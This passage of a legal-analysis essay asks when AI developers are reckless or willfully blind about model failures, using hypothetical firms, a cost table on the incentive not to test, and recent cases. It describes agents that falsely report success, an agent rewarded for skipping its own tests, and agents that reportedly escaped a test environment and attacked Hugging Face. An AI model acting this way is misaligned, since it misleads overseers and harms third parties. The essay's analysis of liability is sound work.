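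Birch runs the test, finds that 5% of its agent's reports of success are false, and releases the agent. Birch knows the rate, though not which reports are false, so it isn't blind. Whether it is reckless depends on whether the risk is justified. The risk might be justified if Birch publishes the figure and its customers can easily check the work. It is much harder to justify if customers use the agent to run hospital equipment and Birch doesn't warn them. If Birch advertises that the agent always verifies its work, it is also making a claim it knows is false.

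Cedar schedules the test, sees worrying results in an early trial, and cancels the remaining trials because it expects bad results. This case comes closest to meeting the two-part test for willful blindness, which requires believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Cedar's lawyers would probably say that the company canceled the trials to save money. On the *Heredia* majority's view, that motive hardly matters if Cedar's suspicion was strong enough, but on Glanville Williams's view it matters a great deal.

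The engineer who saw the early results and the manager who canceled the test may be different people. Suppose the manager knew nothing about the results and was cutting every test that took more than four hours. If we combine what the two knew and did, as in the bank case, then Cedar suspected a problem and canceled the test. I think the critics are right to object to this use of collective knowledge. Willful blindness requires someone to avoid the truth because of what they suspect, and nobody here did that. The answer would change if Cedar's executives had told engineers to keep such results to themselves, because the executives would then have deliberately kept themselves ignorant.

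A developer could also use training to avoid learning about its model's failures. Suppose Cedar expected its agent's own tests to leave a record of failures, and rewarded the agent for not running them so that no record would exist. This would resemble Pentalpha's decision to hire a lawyer without telling him that it had copied the fryer. The model's blindness would then be Cedar's, whether or not the model suspected anything.

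By contrast, a developer that uses ordinary binary grading to raise accuracy, without considering how it affects the model's willingness to admit what it doesn't know, is at most negligent. It is more culpable once its researchers have read Kalai and colleagues' work or have seen abstention fall to zero in their own experiments. If it then keeps using this grading without good reason, in a product where false confidence is dangerous, it may be reckless.

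### Does it pay not to test?

A company has a reason not to look for faults if knowing about them leaves it legally worse off. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behavior, and that those who could foresee it with enough time and resources currently have the least incentive to try.

The strength of this incentive depends on what the company can do about a fault it finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious fault, and that testing for it is free. If the company releases a faulty product, it pays $10 million in damages, or $30 million if it knew about the fault. The table gives the company's expected costs, in millions of dollars, if it always chooses the cheaper of fixing the fault and paying damages.

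| Rule | Don't test | Test, when a fix costs 4 | Test, when a fix costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher damages for knowledge | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Equal damages with or without knowledge | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Under the first rule, the company gains from testing when the fix is cheap and loses when the fix is expensive. Binary grading creates much the same incentives for models.

The second row shows strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew, so testing never makes it worse off. But strict liability also makes a careful developer pay for faults that no test would have found, which may keep some useful products off the market.

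The US Constitution also limits strict liability for false statements about people. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output should get the same protection as a newspaper's. A public figure would then have to show that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A private person would have to show at least negligence on matters of public concern. Strict liability might be possible on private matters, but almost all states require negligence there too.

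Another solution is a duty to test. In the example, a $6 million penalty would raise the expected cost of not testing to $11 million, making it more expensive than testing even when the fix costs $20 million. But a company can satisfy such a duty with a test it expects to pass. To prevent this, Rane proposes legal presumptions against AI developers, which they could rebut by publishing full analyses of a model's behavior or by having independent parties test it on a representative sample of its real uses. She also wants developers to release data and code that outsiders can verify.

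The willful blindness doctrine is a partial solution, because it denies companies like Cedar the benefit of not knowing. But it does nothing about Alder, and it might even encourage companies to avoid the early trials that raise suspicions.

The incentive not to test may also be weaker than it looks, at least in criminal law. According to Just Security, awareness of general risks is unlikely to make a developer criminally liable. Just Security advises companies that their best protection is being able to show they are committed to assessing risks, and that suppressing internal warnings could expose them to prosecution. On that view, Cedar faces more legal risk from canceling its test than Birch does from its 5% figure.

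### What courts and prosecutors have done

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia defamation case, the radio host Mark Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault partly because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it could invent facts. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company knew or strongly suspected that the statement about him was false. By this reasoning, even a precise measurement of how often a model makes things up would not establish that its developer knew a particular statement was false.

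A complaint could supply that knowledge. Volokh thinks a company is very unlikely to know in advance that its program will defame a particular person, but that once the victim points out the error, the company should have to take reasonable steps to block it. He compares ignoring the complaint to a Supreme Court case in which nobody at a newspaper listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it was accusing. The Court called this "purposeful avoidance of the truth", which is close to willful blindness. His proposal suits a made-up criminal conviction better than an agent that falsely reports success, because nobody can list in advance every false report a filter would need to block.

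Companies can also be held liable without proof that they knew of a problem. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

Criminal cases against companies have been harder to win. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the fuel tank's design. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and the backup driver faced charges instead.

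Judge Kleinfeld's FedEx hypothetical in *Heredia* also became a real prosecution seven years later. In 2014, federal prosecutors accused the company of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security reports that the trial judge had doubted whether prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed illegally.

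The most direct test for an AI developer so far is in Florida, where the Attorney General's Office announced an inquiry in April 2026 into whether OpenAI bore criminal responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, had exchanged messages with ChatGPT. Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it, and Attorney General Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

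ChatGPT isn't a person, so the inquiry has to concern what people at OpenAI knew. Prosecutors demanded two years of policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, along with organizational charts for three dates. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, infer that prosecutors are looking for evidence that the company knew of a risk, that it made design choices despite that risk, and that there was a gap between what it knew and what it told the public. They think the case could depend on whether a failure to act reflected willful blindness or conscious disregard rather than a technical limitation.

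Even proof of willful blindness might not establish criminal liability for aiding a crime. According to Just Security, aiding a crime generally requires a purpose of helping it succeed, and knowledge combined with indifference usually isn't enough. Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not easily for purpose. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that OpenAI says it identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect after learning of the shooting, and informed law enforcement. That helps show the company cooperated afterwards, but the criminal question concerns what it knew before the shooting.

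Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case that depends less on guilty knowledge. The suit, filed in June, alleges negligence, failure to warn, and fraudulent claims about ChatGPT's safety. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. It also asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's reliability and accuracy (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*), which is the part of the request closest to the problem of models that overstate what they have done. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on the motion and no criminal charge against OpenAI.

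Other states have followed. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over what they called "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). California sued in November, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Missing the signs would suggest negligence. Ignoring them would suggest recklessness or, if somebody deliberately avoided confirming what the signs meant, willful blindness. To establish which,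 California would need records of who at OpenAI saw the signs and what they did next.
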